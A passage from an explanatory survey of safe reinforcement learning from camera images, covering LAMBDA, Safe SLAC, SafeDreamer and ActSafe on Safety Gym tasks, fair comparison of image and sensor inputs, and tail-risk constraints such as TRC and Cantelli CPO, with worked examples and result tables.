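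Training five large world models separately would take a lot of memory and computation, so LAMBDA trains one and tracks how its weights change during training. It fits a normal distribution to these weights, and each draw gives a slightly different world model. The sampled models should make similar predictions where data are plentiful, but can differ widely where data are scarce.

At each update, LAMBDA draws five models. From every latent state in a batch of recorded sequences, each model generates an imagined run of 15 steps under the current policy. Two further networks, called critics, estimate the reward and cost that would follow after those 15 steps. The algorithm keeps the highest of the five estimates of return and the highest of the five estimates of cost, which approximates the problem

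$$\max_{\pi}\;\max_{\theta \in \Theta}\; J(\pi, \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\theta \in \Theta}\; J_C(\pi, \theta) \le d,$$

where $\Theta$ is the set of plausible models.

Suppose the five models predict returns of 12, 14, 15, 13 and 16 for a policy, and costs of 18, 22, 31, 20 and 24. The average cost of 23 is under the limit of 25, but LAMBDA uses the highest cost, 31, which is over the limit, so it makes the policy safer. It also uses the highest return, 16, instead of the average of 14, which draws the policy towards behaviour that might bring a high return. The two maxima can come from different models. As data accumulate and the models converge, each maximum should approach the average.

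The highest of five cost estimates is not a guaranteed upper bound on the true cost. If the real environment were like a sixth draw from the same distribution, its cost would exceed all five predictions one time in six. The risk is greater if all the sampled models underestimate cost in the same situations.

To enforce the limit, LAMBDA uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared term to the usual penalty. With $\Delta = J_C - d$, the penalty and the multiplier update are

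$$\Psi = \begin{cases} \lambda_k \Delta + \dfrac{\mu_k}{2}\Delta^2 & \text{if } \lambda_k + \mu_k \Delta \ge 0, \\[2mm] -\dfrac{\lambda_k^2}{2\mu_k} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \max(0,\; \lambda_k + \mu_k \Delta),$$

where the weight $\mu_k$ never decreases during training. The slope of $\Psi$ gives the price the policy currently pays for one more unit of cost, and over the limit it equals $\lambda_k + \mu_k\Delta$. In the first section's example, a plain Lagrangian method raised its multiplier from 0.5 to 0.9 only after an update had left the policy 40 over the limit. With $\mu_k = 0.01$, the augmented version charges 0.9 immediately. The squared term therefore works like the proportional term in a PID controller.

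LAMBDA updates its policy by backpropagating gradients of the imagined return and cost through its world model to the actions that led to them. CPO has no world model, so it has to estimate the gradients of return and cost from sampled actions.

Because Safety Gym's cost is either 0 or 1, As and colleagues trained a classifier to predict it. Unsafe steps are rare, so they gave errors on those steps more weight in training. This weighting also raises the predicted probability that a step is unsafe. With a weight of 10, a perfectly trained classifier would predict about 34% for a step whose true probability of being unsafe is 5%. This makes the agent more cautious, in addition to the caution that comes from the sampled models.

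### What LAMBDA achieved on SG6

Yarden As and colleagues trained LAMBDA on the six SG6 tasks from 64 by 64 pixel images taken by the robot's camera. They used a cost limit of 25 and five random seeds, and tested each final policy for ten episodes of 1,000 steps.

| Task | Training steps | Return | Cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 18.8 | 11.2 | 0.034 |
| PointGoal2 | 1 million | 13.3 | 9.1 | 0.043 |
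| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 16.7 | 23.1 | 0.036 |
| PointPush1 | 2 million | 0.3 | 21.4 | 0.017 |
| PointButton1 | 2 million | 5.4 | 21.7 | 0.038 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 2 million | 5.9 | 11.4 | 0.046 |

LAMBDA's average cost is below 25 on every task, but by less than 4 on CarGoal1, PointPush1 and PointButton1. That margin is small for 50 test episodes when costs vary a lot between episodes. The other three results are clearer. On DoggoGoal1, LAMBDA learned to walk to the goals even though the images contain no information about the robot's joint angles.

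LAMBDA's average score also depends heavily on the Doggo task, where its return was 5.4 times that of the reference PPO agent. Its normalized return averages 1.53 across all six SG6 tasks, but 0.75 across the five tasks other than Doggo.

During training, however, LAMBDA's cost rate exceeded 0.025, the rate that matches the limit, on five of the six tasks. On PointGoal1 it took about 34,000 unsafe steps in a million. Such short runs leave little time for safe later episodes to bring the average down, but the harm is still real. In their conclusion, As and colleagues left safety during learning as an open problem and suggested giving the model prior knowledge of which states are unsafe.

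PointPush1 is the one task on which LAMBDA learned almost nothing. While the robot pushes the box, the box blocks the robot's view of the goal. To check that this was the cause, As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, and LAMBDA then solved the task within the limit. A version of LAMBDA without any cost term also failed on the original task, so the constraint did not cause the failure.

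Removing the cost term did not increase LAMBDA's return on PointGoal1, CarGoal1 or PointButton1. A variant that averaged the five models instead of taking the highest estimates was generally less safe and had lower returns, and it failed to solve PointButton1. The optimistic and pessimistic estimates therefore contribute to LAMBDA's results.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. LAMBDA makes 100 updates per real episode, and each update imagines 15 steps ahead from every state in 32 sequences of 50 states, using each of five models. That comes to 12 million imagined steps for every 1,000 real ones. A million real steps cover only about half an hour of simulated time for the Point robot, but training on them took about 18 hours on one 2018-era graphics card.

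### Safe SLAC: a latent state without imagined runs

Safe SLAC reduces this computation by leaving out the imagined experience. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) extended Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic (SLAC), which combines a latent model with the off-policy algorithm SAC. The latent model learns to predict the next image, the reward and, in the safe version, the cost. Its predictions only shape the latent state $z$, so that $z$ contains the information that matters for reward and safety.

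The rest works much as in SAC-Lagrangian, with $z$ in place of the sensor readings. A safety critic predicts costs, and the multiplier $\lambda$ weights these predictions. Before this training begins, the agent takes 60,000 steps with random actions, and the latent model trains on them for 30,000 updates.

Some state-based methods raise the multiplier $\lambda$ when the safety critic predicts a cost above the limit. Hogewind and colleagues found that their critic's predictions were too biased for this, and that the agent did not learn safe policies. They instead used the undiscounted cost of each real training episode. If the critic always predicts a cost that is too low, real episodes still exceed the limit, and $\lambda$ keeps rising until it makes up for the error.

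Hogewind and colleagues tested Safe SLAC on SG6 with three seeds and the usual limit of 25, and compared it with the published LAMBDA scores. Safe SLAC met the limit on nearly all tasks and earned more reward than LAMBDA on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. On PointGoal2 it was slightly behind LAMBDA after 1 million steps, matched it after about 40% more data, and was clearly ahead after 2 million steps. On PointPush1 it was safe but, like LAMBDA, made little progress.

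They attribute LAMBDA's lower returns to its pessimism. This is plausible for the two Point Goal tasks, where LAMBDA's final costs of 11.2 and 9.1 used less than half of the allowance, and a policy that takes a few more unsafe steps could reach more goals. The explanation does not fit CarGoal1 well, where LAMBDA had a cost of 23.1 and still earned less. For PointGoal2, they also argue that LAMBDA had stopped improving before 1 million steps, but nobody in this comparison trained it for longer.

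On DoggoGoal1, Safe SLAC earned a far higher return than the other algorithms with the multiplier's default learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$, but its average cost was slightly over the limit. Raising the rate to $6 \times 10^{-6}$, which makes the multiplier grow three times as fast for the same excess cost, improved safety considerably and lowered the return. The trade-off between reward and cost therefore depended on a setting that is supposed to affect only how quickly training reaches that trade-off. The adjusted run is also weaker evidence than the others, because Hogewind and colleagues chose its rate after seeing the first result.

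The Safe SLAC paper gives the default as $2 \times 10^{-6}$ in its text but as $2 \times 10^{-4}$, a hundred times as much, in the appendix's list of settings. Anyone who reruns Safe SLAC from the appendix may be testing a rather different algorithm.

Safe SLAC took moderately less computing time than LAMBDA, completing a million steps on PointGoal1 in 10 hours and 14 minutes, compared with 13 hours and 20 minutes for LAMBDA on the same hardware.

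### SafeDreamer: planning before each action

*SafeDreamer* relies on the world model even more than LAMBDA does. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) added costs to DreamerV3, a general-purpose algorithm based on a newer version of the same world model. They aimed for almost no unsafe steps, rather than 25 per episode.

SafeDreamer has three versions. The simplest, called online safety-reward planning (OSRP), searches for a good plan before every action:

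1. It draws 500 sequences of 15 actions from a normal distribution.
2. The world model predicts the rewards and costs of each sequence.
3. If too few sequences meet the cost limit, the planner ranks all of them by predicted cost, lowest first. Otherwise it discards the unsafe ones and ranks the rest by predicted return.
4. It fits a new normal distribution to the best sequences and starts again from the first step.

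After six rounds, the robot carries out the first action of a plan drawn from the final distribution, then plans again. Each decision requires predicting 45,000 steps.

To decide whether a plan is safe, the planner scales its predicted cost up to a whole episode:

$$\hat{J}_C = \frac{L}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \hat{c}_t \le d,$$

ignoring discounting, with a plan length of $H = 15$ and an episode length of $L$. The image experiments used $d = 2$. If $L$ is 1,000, the predicted costs in a plan can add up to at most 0.03. Each action lasts four simulator steps, so if $L$ counts actions instead, it is 250 and the total can be 0.12. Either way, the planner rejects any plan with one step that the model confidently predicts to be unsafe. Huang and colleagues did not set $d$ to zero because the model predicts a small positive cost even in completely safe states, and the planner would then reject everything.

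A plan of 15 actions covers only 60 simulator steps, so its predicted cost leaves out any danger just beyond that point. The second version, OSRP-Lag, adds a cost critic that estimates these later costs. It ranks the safe plans by predicted return minus $\lambda$ times the predicted long-term cost, and a PID controller sets $\lambda$ from the costs of real episodes.

The third version, BSRP-Lag, drops the search because planning before every action can be too slow for a real-time system. It uses the model only during training, to generate imagined runs of 15 steps, and updates an ordinary policy with the same kind of augmented Lagrangian as LAMBDA. Unlike LAMBDA, it doesn't sample a set of models or take a worst-case estimate.

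### How much safer SafeDreamer is

Huang and colleagues tested all three versions on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks: PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointButton1, PointPush1 and CarGoal1. Each run lasted 2 million steps, with five runs per task, and the robot had a front and a rear camera. They report that BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost, and that its final cost was close to zero.

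SafeDreamer also completed the tasks, so it did not avoid cost simply by keeping the robot still. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1 it matched the return of DreamerV3, which ignores cost. In one of Safety-Gymnasium's car-racing tasks, BSRP-Lag had a return of 25.3 and a cost of 0.4, against 32.2 and 56.4 for DreamerV3. Its return was about a fifth lower, but it avoided nearly all of the unsafe steps.

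The cost limit complicates the comparison with LAMBDA behind the figure of 94.3%. LAMBDA ran with a limit of 2, although its developers had designed and tuned it with a limit of 25. It also applies the limit to the average of the predicted costs along an imagined run, while Huang and colleagues applied it to the sum for BSRP-Lag because this brought the cost closer to zero. A sum of 15 estimates is 15 times their average, so BSRP-Lag trained under a much stricter constraint at the same nominal limit. Part of the difference in cost may come from this choice rather than from a better world model.

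Safe SLAC may also have been at a disadvantage. It is sensitive to the multiplier learning rate, and Huang and colleagues list $2 \times 10^{-4}$, the value from the appendix, for their rerun.

The three versions of SafeDreamer did well on different tasks. On PointButton1, where gremlins move around, OSRP got more reward than BSRP-Lag, perhaps because fresh planning accounts for where they are heading. BSRP-Lag did better on PointPush1, where it learned to wedge the robot's front into a gap in the middle of the box and push it along quickly. The planners rarely discovered this trick. A random search over 15 actions is unlikely to find such a precise manoeuvre, whereas a policy can refine it over many updates.

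SafeDreamer succeeded on PointPush1, whereas LAMBDA and Safe SLAC had both failed to push the box in Safety Gym. The experiments do not show how much of this improvement came from the algorithm, because the simulator, the cameras and the length of each action had also changed. Huang and colleagues found that the accuracy of the world model matters. Changing the size of its latent state, or how strongly it learns to reconstruct images, greatly affected how far SafeDreamer could reduce cost.

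### ActSafe: exploring only where the model is sure

LAMBDA's pessimism about cost can keep a robot from learning that a route is safe. If the true cost of a shortcut is 10 but the sampled models predict costs as high as 40, the robot will avoid the shortcut and never collect the data that would correct the models. LAMBDA's optimism about reward does not help, because the shortcut's highest predicted cost still exceeds the limit.

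*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) proposes an algorithm with two phases. In the first, the algorithm ignores the task's reward and rewards the robot for visiting states where several world models disagree about what happens next. The highest cost that any model predicts must still be within the limit, so the robot explores the uncertain edges of what it knows to be safe. Data from there reduce the disagreement, which lowers the highest predicted cost and lets more policies meet the limit. In the second phase, the algorithm maximizes the task's reward under the same constraint.

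An idealized form of ActSafe has a stronger guarantee than CPO. With high probability, every policy it runs during training keeps its expected cost within the limit, with no allowance for excess. It also finds a nearly optimal policy, among those it can reach safely, after a finite number of episodes. The proof assumes that the algorithm starts with at least one safe policy, that the environment changes smoothly with the robot's actions, and that a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a margin of error with each prediction, can model the environment. In a test on swinging up a pendulum, this form of ActSafe incurred no cost while learning, but it reached a lower return than the same algorithm without pessimism, which did incur cost.

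Gaussian processes do not scale to camera images, so the pixel-based version replaces them with a group of separately trained Recurrent State Space Models. The theorem does not cover this version, since nothing ensures that the true environment lies within the range of a few neural networks' predictions. The networks also start with random weights, which contain no information about safety. For this reason, As and colleagues gave every algorithm a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which costs did not count, and judged safety only afterwards. They describe this as realistic for a robot that first collects data under supervision.

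In every Safety Gym task tested with the Point robot, using images and ten seeds, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag and CPO, with slightly lower returns than LAMBDA. ActSafe's main improvement is safety during training, where LAMBDA was weakest. The warm-up made up less than 5% of the data, but this is when the robot has learned least.

As and colleagues also removed the reward for progress from three tasks, so the robot earned no reward until it succeeded. ActSafe did far better on these tasks than a version that explored only for the task's reward, and it broke the constraint only once, in a goal-reaching task.

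BSRP-Lag generally had lower returns and was less safe than LAMBDA in these experiments, which contradicts the comparison in *SafeDreamer*. Huang and colleagues used a lower limit, two cameras and longer actions, while As and colleagues followed the set-up that LAMBDA's developers had used. Each algorithm did better in conditions close to those of its original experiments, so neither comparison shows which is safer in general.

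Later work applies world models of this kind to robots outside the benchmark. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot-arm policies to follow written instructions, using imagined video and a Lagrangian multiplier. On SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated arm tasks with obstacles, its share of tasks completed without a collision was 8.25 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method at the level used for training. The policy improves without new unsafe trials, but for each group of four tasks, the method's models must first learn from 1,500 recorded simulator runs, half of which contain collisions.

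## Comparing results from states and from pixels

Agents that learn from camera images sometimes score higher than agents that learn from sensor readings, even though the readings give the distance to each hazard directly. But these agents also differ in learning algorithm, memory and training length. When Tomilin and colleagues trained the same algorithms on the same tasks with each type of input, the agents using images earned lower returns.

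### Where the state-based scores come from

Yarden As and colleagues wrote that LAMBDA "outperforms other model-based and model-free methods" on SG6. LAMBDA learned from images, but the model-free methods in this comparison learned from sensor readings.

Hogewind and colleagues also compared Safe SLAC with state-based agents, but instead of training those agents themselves, they took the scores, along with LAMBDA's, from the paper by As and colleagues. Their comparison is therefore not an independent check. If the state-based agents had poor settings, both pixel-based methods would look better than they should.

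Hogewind and colleagues also do not say how long these agents trained. If the agents trained as long as those in the 2019 experiments, they took ten times as many steps as LAMBDA on PointGoal1 and 50 times as many on DoggoGoal1.

Huang and colleagues trained CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian themselves, using OmniSafe's code. But they compared these agents with SafeDreamer only on versions of PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 in which every agent learned from a state vector. Their image results cover only methods that they class as model-based. Comparing SafeDreamer's image scores with CPO's scores therefore means combining separate experiments.

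Mixed comparisons arise partly because most implementations handle only one kind of input. Huang and colleagues list CPO and the Lagrangian methods as unable to use images, and LAMBDA and Safe SLAC as unable to use sensor vectors. For the Lagrangian methods, the limit is in the existing code rather than the algorithm, since Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian from images by adding a convolutional network.

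### What changes along with the input

The table lists the main differences between the pixel-based experiments and the state-based ones.

| Agents | Input | Simulator | Training steps | Steps per action | Cost limit | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBDA | front camera | Safety Gym | 1 or 2 million | 2 | 25 | world model |
| Safe SLAC | front camera | Safety Gym | 2 million on PointGoal2 | 2 | 25 | latent model, off-policy |
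| SafeDreamer | front and rear cameras | Safety-Gymnasium | 2 million | 4 | 2 | world model |
| CPO and Lagrangian methods, 2019 | standard sensor vector | Safety Gym | 10 million (Doggo: 100 million) | 1 | 25 | model-free, on-policy |
| The same methods, rerun by Huang and colleagues | modified sensor vector | Safety-Gymnasium | not given in the text | not listed | 2 | model-free, on-policy |

Repeating each action shortens the learning problem by reducing the number of decisions in a 1,000-step episode to 500 for LAMBDA and 250 for SafeDreamer. Both predict 15 actions ahead, which covers 30 simulator steps for LAMBDA and 60 for SafeDreamer. But the robot cannot change course during a repeated action. Hogewind and colleagues add up the costs of the repeated steps, so an episode's total cost still includes every unsafe step.

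Huang and colleagues found that four steps per action helped both LAMBDA and SafeDreamer. They used the same setting when they reran Safe SLAC, whose developers had used two steps per action. They also lengthened Safe SLAC's training sequences from 10 to 15. They do not report whether these changes helped Safe SLAC.

A stricter cost limit can reduce the return even when the algorithm and input stay the same. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the return much more than raising it to 35 increased it. When Huang and colleagues varied the limit for one version of SafeDreamer on PointGoal1, lower limits brought the cost closer to zero and tended to reduce the return. Comparing SafeDreamer at a limit of 2 with CPO at a limit of 25 therefore gives SafeDreamer an advantage on cost and CPO an advantage on return.

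Huang and colleagues added a rear view to give planning-based algorithms more information, and changed the sensor vector to make it easier for a model to learn. Both inputs therefore differ from those in the 2019 version.

### Why an agent with a camera can win

LAMBDA's result on DoggoGoal1 is the strongest sign that its advantage comes from its learning method. LAMBDA earned 5.4 times the reference PPO agent's return there without the joint angles that the state-based agents can sense, so better input is unlikely to explain the difference.

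LAMBDA's lead in the SG6 average is much smaller without DoggoGoal1. Its average normalized return on the other five tasks is 0.75, compared with 0.68 for TRPO-Lagrangian in the 2019 experiments. The 0.68 figure assumes that TRPO-Lagrangian earned nothing on DoggoGoal1, and the comparison assumes that both papers normalized with the same PPO scores.

LAMBDA and Safe SLAC also learn more from each real step than CPO does, because they reuse stored data. LAMBDA adds about 12 billion imagined steps to every million real ones. Comparing agents after equal numbers of real steps shows which one needs less interaction with the environment, but the agents have had very different amounts of training.

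The methods also differ in memory. The policy networks in the 2019 experiments used only the current sensor readings, while LAMBDA and Safe SLAC keep information from earlier images in their latent states.

Hogewind and colleagues tested two ways of using past images on PointGoal2. They gave one version of Safe SLAC's policy a latent state inferred from the whole episode so far, and the other only a short history of images and actions. Both learned to stay within the cost limit, but the version with the latent state earned a higher return. Both used the same camera, so an agent's return can depend on how it uses past observations as well as on the kind of input.

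Some versions of SafeDreamer also search through possible plans before every action, whereas CPO's policy network picks an action directly from the current readings. A state-based agent could plan this way too.

These advantages do not always make up for missing information. On PointPush1, the state-based agents earned much more reward than LAMBDA or Safe SLAC. Hogewind and colleagues see this as evidence that the pixel-based agents failed because the box blocked the camera. The explanation is plausible, since the box does not block the sensor readings.

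### Point Goal in numbers

Published results for level 1 of Point Goal show how much a comparison depends on which state-based agent is used. The CPO and CSPO results below come from the 2026 CSPO experiments.

| Agent | Input | Simulator | Training steps | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBDA | images | Safety Gym | 1 million | 18.8 | 11.2 |
| CPO | sensor readings | Safety-Gymnasium | 10 million | 22.6 | 26.9 |
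| CSPO | sensor readings | Safety-Gymnasium | 10 million | 23.8 | under 25 |

Under Ray and colleagues' ranking rule, LAMBDA beats CPO because CPO exceeds the limit of 25 by about two unsafe steps per episode. CSPO meets the limit and has a higher return than LAMBDA, but the rule ranks two safe agents only if they trained for the same number of steps, and CSPO trained for ten times as many as LAMBDA.

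How LAMBDA compares with CPO on Point Goal depends on how long CPO is trained. Liu and colleagues trained CPO for at most 3 million steps, and its return was 7.1. LAMBDA's return is more than two and a half times that. When CPO was trained for 10 million steps, its return was higher than LAMBDA's.

Cost rates can also be misleading when runs differ this much in length. LAMBDA's rate of 0.034 on this task means about 34,000 unsafe steps. An agent that stayed exactly at the limit for 10 million steps would have a lower rate, 0.025, but would take 250,000 unsafe steps.

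These numbers don't isolate the effect of the input, because Ji and colleagues adjusted the Point robot for Safety-Gymnasium and the two papers evaluated their agents differently.

State-based agents can also learn from little data. On Point Button, the TD3 version of Liu and colleagues' off-policy method SGPC reached a return of 33.8 at a cost of 8.8 after 3 million steps. LAMBDA reached a return of 5.4 at a cost of 21.7 after 2 million. These results come from different simulators too, but the gap in return is far larger than the difference in training length. This suggests that although the pixel-based methods are more data-efficient than CPO, they are not more data-efficient than state-based methods in general.

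### The same algorithms on both inputs

Tomilin and colleagues kept the task and the algorithm fixed and changed the input. They trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS in CRAX from sensor vectors, the robot's own camera or an outside camera. Each run lasted 500 million steps with a cost limit of 25, and they used ten seeds. The comparison covers level 1 of the three tasks on which training from images worked at all.

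The table gives the return and then the cost of each algorithm when it learned from sensor vectors.

| Algorithm | Point Goal | Point Push | Point Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.6 / 100.4 | 64.5 / 227.7 | 127.0 / 45.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 / 24.9 | 26.6 / 17.6 | 89.9 / 25.3 |
| P3O | 33.6 / 25.2 | 47.7 / 26.7 | 96.7 / 29.0 |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 / 25.1 | 64.3 / 24.4 | 88.7 / 32.5 |

The paper shows the image results only as a bar chart, without exact figures. Every algorithm had a lower return with the robot's own camera than with sensor vectors, and a still lower return with the outside camera. No algorithm learned to push the box in Point Push from the outside camera's images. With images, results also varied more between runs and the cost limit was harder to meet, especially with the outside camera.

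PPO, which ignores costs, lost return as well, so the lower returns are not just the price of staying safe with poorer information.

The effect on safety is harder to judge because the algorithms sometimes exceeded the cost limit even when using sensor vectors. Only three of the nine results for constrained algorithms in the table are below the limit of 25. Most of the others are close to it, but P3O and FOCOPS are clearly over it on Point Circle. If an algorithm exceeds the limit on that task when using images, the images may be only part of the reason.

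The comparison between the two cameras is the best controlled, because both used the same image size and network design. The outside camera gave lower returns despite its wider view, probably because the policy has to infer the robot's position and heading from the image. Camera position can therefore change a score considerably, which makes it harder to compare SafeDreamer's two-camera results with LAMBDA's.

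The comparison between sensor vectors and images is less controlled because the networks and training also differed. The vector policy had four hidden layers of 32 units. For images, a convolutional network produced 1,024 features for a policy with two layers of 256 units, and the researchers shifted the training images by up to four pixels. Some of these differences are unavoidable, since images need a different kind of network.

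More importantly, the sensor vector includes velocities, while the image policy received only one frame at a time. An agent with memory could estimate velocity from successive frames, so this experiment may overstate how much worse images are for agents like LAMBDA. Tomilin and colleagues did not test model-based methods, so their results can't confirm this or rule it out.

The training settings may also have favoured sensor vectors. The researchers ran their hyperparameter sweeps on vectors, where changing PPO's clip value more than tripled PPO-Lagrangian's return on Point Push. A similar sweep on images might narrow the gap. But the gap favoured vectors for all four algorithms on all three tasks, so one unlucky setting is unlikely to explain it.

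CRAX could support a more precise test, because it lets the policy and the critics use different inputs. The critics could learn from sensor vectors, which give better information for estimating future cost, while the policy still acts on images. A large improvement over the ordinary image runs would suggest that the main problem is estimating cost. In the published image runs, the policy and critics shared one image encoder.

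Huang and colleagues also ran SafeDreamer on both sensor vectors and images. From vectors, it earned more reward at lower cost than CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, which reduced their costs but struggled to earn high returns. Since all of these agents learned from vectors, SafeDreamer's advantage cannot have come from images. However, a learned model alone was not enough to combine high returns with low cost. MBPPO-Lag, which combines a Lagrangian version of PPO with learned models, stopped improving its return once its cost was fairly low.

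This comparison also has weaknesses. Huang and colleagues set the limit for the model-free methods to 2, although researchers usually run them at 25. They also enlarged these methods' networks from two layers of 64 units to four layers of 512, to make the comparison with larger model-based networks fairer. The larger networks may not have helped CPO, which stayed closer to the limit in later codebases that used small networks.

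SafeDreamer reached almost zero cost from both inputs, so a sensor vector is not necessary for a very safe final policy on these tasks. But its results do not measure the effect of the input, because Huang and colleagues changed other parts of the method along with it:

| | Sensor vectors | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | 0 | 2 |
| Source of predicted costs | reconstructed sensor readings | learned cost model |
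| Plans proposed by a reward-seeking policy | 25 per round, besides 500 random ones | none |

The most important difference between the image and vector versions is how they predict costs. With images, errors in the learned cost model ruled out a cost limit of 0. With sensor vectors, the researchers calculated costs from the world model's reconstructed readings. This seems to require a known rule for turning readings into costs, which would give the vector version extra knowledge about safety. The paper also shows the vector results only as curves, so readers can't determine the exact difference in return or cost between the two inputs.

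### Conditions for a fair comparison

Comparing whole systems is useful for someone choosing between them. LAMBDA's results, for example, show that an agent with one camera can learn a safe final policy from relatively few real steps. To find out whether images or sensor readings are the better input, an experiment has to meet stricter conditions:

- Both agents use the same learning algorithm. Otherwise, a result like LAMBDA's on DoggoGoal1 may come from the world model.
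- Both agents have memory, or both inputs include information about motion. In CRAX, the sensor vector includes velocities that a single image lacks.
- The robot, layouts, cost function and simulator version are the same. LAMBDA's Point robot differs from the one in the CSPO experiments.
- Both agents take the same number of real steps, and the researchers report scores at several points in training. CPO's return on Point Goal was 7.1 in a short run and 22.6 in a long one.
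- Each action lasts the same number of steps. The figure is two for LAMBDA and four for SafeDreamer.
- Both agents have the same cost limit and learn about costs in the same way. SafeDreamer's two versions differ on both points.
- The researchers describe every camera and every change to the sensor vector, and test more than one viewpoint if they want to draw conclusions about images in general. In CRAX, moving the camera was enough to lower the return.
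- The researchers tune the settings for each input with equal effort. In CRAX, one setting more than tripled a return without any change of input.
- The paper gives returns and costs as numbers, with the variation between runs. Without them, readers can see from CRAX's bars that images did worse but cannot calculate exactly by how much.

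## What an average cost below the limit shows

A policy passes the Safety Gym benchmark if, on average, at most 25 of the 1,000 steps in an episode are unsafe. This average doesn't show how serious each unsafe step is, or whether the unsafe steps are spread over many episodes or concentrated in a few. Some later algorithms therefore limit unsafe steps in the worst episodes, while safety filters block unsafe actions before the robot carries them out.

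### Two policies with the same average

Suppose policy A has a cost of 20 in every episode, while policy B has a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 200 in the tenth. Both average 20, so both satisfy any limit above 20. CPO does not distinguish between them, because its guarantee concerns expected cost, and neither does a Lagrangian method whose multiplier depends only on the average cost.

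The difference matters only for some kinds of harm. If each unsafe step wears down a joint slightly, 200 unsafe steps do the same damage in one episode as they do spread over ten. But if the robot overheats after 100 unsafe steps in an episode, policy A never overheats and policy B overheats in every tenth episode.

Policy B is also hard to test. Its cost has a standard deviation of 60, so the average over 100 test episodes has a standard error of 6, which is more than the policy's margin of 5 below the limit. A test of ten episodes has a 35% chance of containing no bad episodes, which gives a measured average of zero, and a 26% chance of containing two or more, which gives a measured average of 40 or higher.

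### TRC: a limit on the worst episodes

Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, replaced CPO's limit on average cost with a limit on the average cost of the worst episodes. This average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. Their constraint is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le \frac{d}{1-\gamma},$$

where $C$ is the discounted cost of one episode and $\alpha$ is the fraction of episodes that count as the worst. They set $\alpha = 0.125$ and $d = 0.025$ per step, the equivalent of 25 per 1,000 steps.

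Estimating this tail directly would take many episodes, so TRC assumes that episode costs follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The tail average is then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \approx \mu + \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma,$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. With $\alpha = 0.125$, the factor in front of $\sigma$ is 1.65. Ignoring discounting, the formula gives 20 for policy A and $20 + 1.65 \times 60 \approx 119$ for policy B, so only policy A meets a limit of 25. The true tail average of policy B is 160, so the normal assumption underestimates the danger here but still rejects the policy.

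To estimate $\sigma$, TRC trains an extra network that predicts the square of the future cost. The rest of the method follows CPO, with surrogates for both the mean and the mean square, and a recovery step that reduces the estimated tail cost.

Kim and Oh tested TRC on Safety Gym's Goal task with five training runs per robot, using a smoothed cost that rises near the edge of a hazard. The table shows the robots' hazard violations, converted to a rate per 1,000 steps.

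| Robot | TRC: average | TRC: worst 12.5% | CPO: average | CPO: worst 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 3 | 17 | 20 | 58 |
| Car | 2 | 16 | 11 | 41 |
| Doggo | 4 | 19 | 21 | 56 |

CPO's average cost is below the limit of 25 with every robot, so it would pass the usual test, but the costs of its worst episodes are far above the limit. A stricter limit on the average might also have lowered the costs of those episodes. Kim and Oh allowed for this by running CPO at limits equivalent to 5, 10 and 25 and reporting the best result.

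The tail figures were calculated with the normal formula rather than measured from the worst episodes. The headline claim is a 1.93-fold improvement over the next best method. On the three Safety Gym robots, the score is return divided by one plus the number of violations, so part of the improvement comes from lower cost rather than better task performance. The gains on these robots were 1.55, 1.21 and 1.06 times, an average of 1.27. A fourth experiment, on a physical robot, had a gain of 3.91 times, which raised the overall average to 1.93.

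### Cantelli CPO: a limit on the chance of a violation

A designer may care less about the average cost than about how often an episode's cost is too high. The constraint is then $P(C > \ell) \le \varepsilon$, where $\ell$ is the highest acceptable cost of a single episode and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. CPO can handle this if each episode's cost is redefined as 1 when the original cost exceeds $\ell$ and 0 otherwise. But if $\varepsilon$ is 2% and each update uses 100 episodes, a policy that just meets the constraint provides only about two violations per update to learn from.

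Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead use an inequality that holds for any cost distribution with a finite variance:

$$P(C \ge \ell) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell - \mu)^2} \qquad \text{if } \mu < \ell.$$

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\varepsilon$ gives the constraint

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1} \;\le\; \ell.$$

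For $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the square root is 7, so the limit must be at least seven standard deviations above the mean. Every episode with a cost helps estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so the estimate stays stable as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. This advantage disappears if nearly all episodes have no cost.

CPO needs a cost for each step, but the variance depends on the square of the episode's total cost. The algorithm, called Canary, therefore sets each step's cost to the amount by which the step raises that square. Without discounting, this is $c_t^2 + 2y_tc_t$, where $y_t$ is the episode's cost so far. An unsafe step adds 1 at the start of an episode but 61 once the episode has a cost of 30, so training penalizes unsafe steps more when the episode's cost is already high. The policy can only adjust for this if its input includes $y_t$, so Canary adds it.

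A third policy, C, shows the drawback of assuming nothing about the distribution. It has a cost of 200 in one episode out of 200 and no cost in the others.

| Policy | Average cost | TRC's tail estimate | True chance of exceeding 25 | Canary's $\mu + 7\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| B | 20 | 119 | 10% | 440 |
| C | 1 | 24 | 0.5% | 100 |

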